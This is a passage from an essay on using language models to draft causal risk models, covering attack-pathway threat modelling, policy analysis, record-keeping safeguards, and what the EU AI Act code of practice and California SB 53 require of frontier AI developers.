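The value of a drafted list of attack pathways depends on how long each suggestion takes to check, as well as on how many are useful. Suppose a language model suggests 40 pathways, and four are both realistic and new to the team. If a specialist can judge each one in five minutes, the review takes 200 minutes, or 50 minutes per useful pathway. Few workshops can match that, so the draft is well worth reviewing. If each suggestion instead needs a two-day test, the review takes 80 days, or 20 days per useful pathway, and the draft may not be worth reviewing even though its precision is still 10%.

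A team can do less testing by having a specialist screen the list first. But a specialist who has just rejected 30 bad suggestions may dismiss a good one that sounds strange. A second reviewer could check a random sample of the rejected items to estimate how often this happens.

For this use, a team should encourage the model to suggest more than the team will use. The team can ask several models, ask about one part of the system at a time, and accept duplicates and rough wording. People then have to work out whether the attacker in each pathway would have the necessary motive, access and skills, whether existing defences would stop the attack, and which steps are hardest. They should also decide who may see the result, because a detailed description of an attack can help attackers as well as defenders, as Jackson and colleagues point out.

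Teams could rely on language models more if they recorded what happened to the models' suggestions. If testers confirm most of the pathways that a model rates as realistic, and second reviewers find almost nothing of value among those it rates as unrealistic, the model could do the first screening itself. But a good record on phishing would not justify letting it screen suggestions about biological weapons, because its knowledge of the two subjects may be very different.

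In threat modelling, false suggestions matter less than omissions, but omissions become serious if testers use the threat model as their test plan. They will then look only for the attacks it lists, and the company may present their results as evidence that the system is safe. The draft is then part of a safety case, even if nobody calls it that, and should meet the same standard.

### Policy analysis

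A policy analyst wants to predict the effects of a policy, such as a change in who can use an AI system. The prediction can be right even if the causal model leaves out many pathways to harm, as long as the policy doesn't affect them. But the model must have the right variables and arrows between the policy and its effects, and the analyst must adjust for the right variables.

Suppose two groups of companies would each suffer 100 break-ins a year. One group installs an AI monitoring tool, which prevents 20 break-ins and detects 64 of the other 80. The second group doesn't have the tool and detects 30 of its 100. The records therefore show 64 break-ins with the tool and 30 without it. If a drafted graph has an arrow from monitoring to "incidents" and doesn't distinguish break-ins from recorded break-ins, the analyst will conclude that the tool more than doubles the number of attacks, when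 it reduces them by 20%.

Even a graph that makes this distinction could mislead the analyst. Companies may buy the tool because they have been attacked, in which case break-ins lead to monitoring as well as being affected by it. Large companies may also attract more attacks and spend more on security, which would make company size a confounder.

A language model can be very useful for proposing confounders, listing a policy's side effects and drawing an alternative graph in which a key arrow is reversed. An analyst must then decide which of these suggestions are correct by defining exactly what the policy would change, finding evidence for the direction of each arrow on the path to the outcome, and checking that every variable they adjust for is a confounder rather than a mediator or collider.

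People may also respond to the policy. If attackers who fail at monitored companies turn to unmonitored ones, 10 of the 20 prevented break-ins might happen elsewhere, halving the policy's true benefit. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models are static and don't capture how attackers and defenders adapt to each other. A language model may identify that such shifts occur, but it probably can't determine how large this one would be.

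Experiments would give the best reason to rely more on drafts. In an uplift study, researchers give some people access to an AI system and measure how much better they do at a task than people without it. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results of such studies with a risk model's estimates. Before each study, a team could have a language model draft a graph and predict the effect, then count how often the predictions get the direction and rough size right. The team could do the same for real policies whose effects became known after the model's training ended. A consistently good record would support using drafts for similar policies, perhaps with an analyst checking only the arrows that affect the answer.

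### Safeguards for any use

All three uses become safer if the team records a source for every arrow. The team should note whether each source is an experiment, an incident, an expert's opinion or speculation, and who read it. Someone has to read each source because language models sometimes invent references, and a real article may mention both variables without supporting a causal link between them. Ten articles that repeat one company's warning should count as one source. The team should also explain its most important decisions to leave out an arrow.

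Safety engineers already keep similar records. Feakins and colleagues describe hazard logs, which organisations use to track hazards and can link to the actions assigned for each one. Jackson and colleagues propose recording the assumptions behind each parameter in an AI risk model, along with the evidence for them, and keeping that record up to date. The team can then revise the risk model when an assumption fails or a much more capable AI system comes out, instead of waiting for an annual review. A language model could help by monitoring the news for reports that contradict an arrow in the causal model.

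Another safeguard is to have experts draft their own version before they see the language model's. This stops the model's draft from influencing theirs and makes the capture-recapture estimate possible, but it takes up some of the time that the model's draft was supposed to save. A quicker option is to have only two experts work without the model's draft and let the others start from it. If those two include several pathways that the others don't, the draft may be narrowing the others' thinking, although two people are too few to be sure.

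A team can also keep several rival graphs instead of choosing one. Jackson and colleagues recommend using multiple models because agreement between them increases confidence, while disagreement shows which assumptions matter most. They compare this with weather forecasting, where forecasters combine models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. AI risk modellers can't yet weight their models this way because they have so few outcomes to check predictions against. They can still check whether every graph favours the same safeguard. Such agreement is less reassuring if one language model drew all the graphs, since they may all lack the same variable.

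Sensitivity analysis shows how much a model's result depends on uncertain inputs. Analysts usually vary the numbers, but they can also add, remove or reverse an arrow and see whether the decision changes. If large changes to an input barely affect the result, the team can spend its time on something else. A stable result can still be wrong, though, because the model may be missing a pathway.

The team can include missing pathways in the analysis by giving them their own probability. Suppose the 26 pathways from the earlier example have a combined probability of 0.5% a year, and the company's limit is 1%. The missing pathways can then add about 0.5% before the total exceeds the limit. Four missing pathways would have to be, on average, 6.5 times as likely as the listed ones to use up this margin, while 14 would only have to be about 1.9 times as likely. The safety claim therefore depends heavily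 on whether the two lists were independent, and an analyst who varied only the 26 listed probabilities would not have discovered this.

### What the law requires

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems now have legal reasons to analyse these risks. The EU AI Act's code of practice, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, commits signatories to developing scenarios for each systemic risk (Measure 2.2) and then modelling the risk using "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" (Measure 3.3). The modelling must build on those scenarios and take into account other evidence, which can come from sources such as research literature, incident data and expert interviews.

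Measure 3.3 covers systemic risk modelling, which the code defines as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise. Measure 3.4 requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but lets them use categories such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of numbers. A company can therefore follow the code without building a Bayesian network or calculating expected losses.

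Neither measure mentions using language models to draft causal models, so the code doesn't explicitly allow or forbid it. It is less clear whether such a draft would count as state of the art, which the code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice. Jackson and colleagues say there is no consensus on what this means for AI risk modelling. A company that relied on a draft with little review would have trouble arguing that it met the standard, because there is little evidence that such drafts are complete. An expert team that used a language model to extend its own work would have a better argument.

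Recording a source and a reviewer for each arrow would also help companies meet the code's reporting rules. Before releasing an AI model, companies must describe the results of their risk modelling to the EU's AI Office and explain their assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model (Measure 7.3). They must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for considering the risk acceptable would no longer hold (Measure 7.2). If they rely on a particular state-of-the-art method, they must keep a justification for choosing it (Measure 10.1). The code generally requires independent outsiders to help test the AI model, but Measure 3.3 doesn't require anyone outside the company to review the causal model.

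Signing the code is voluntary. Companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the overview says the European Commission could begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026.

California's SB 53 is less specific and doesn't require a causal graph, a risk model or any particular method. According to the unofficial copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

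However, its definition of catastrophic risk raises causal questions. It covers foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a substantially similar form. To apply the definition, a company has to consider what would probably happen without its model, as analysts do when they estimate uplift.

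SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that published an unreviewed draft as a full account of its risks might struggle to show that this was reasonable. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Companies must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but no independent auditor has to check the causal reasoning behind their published summaries.
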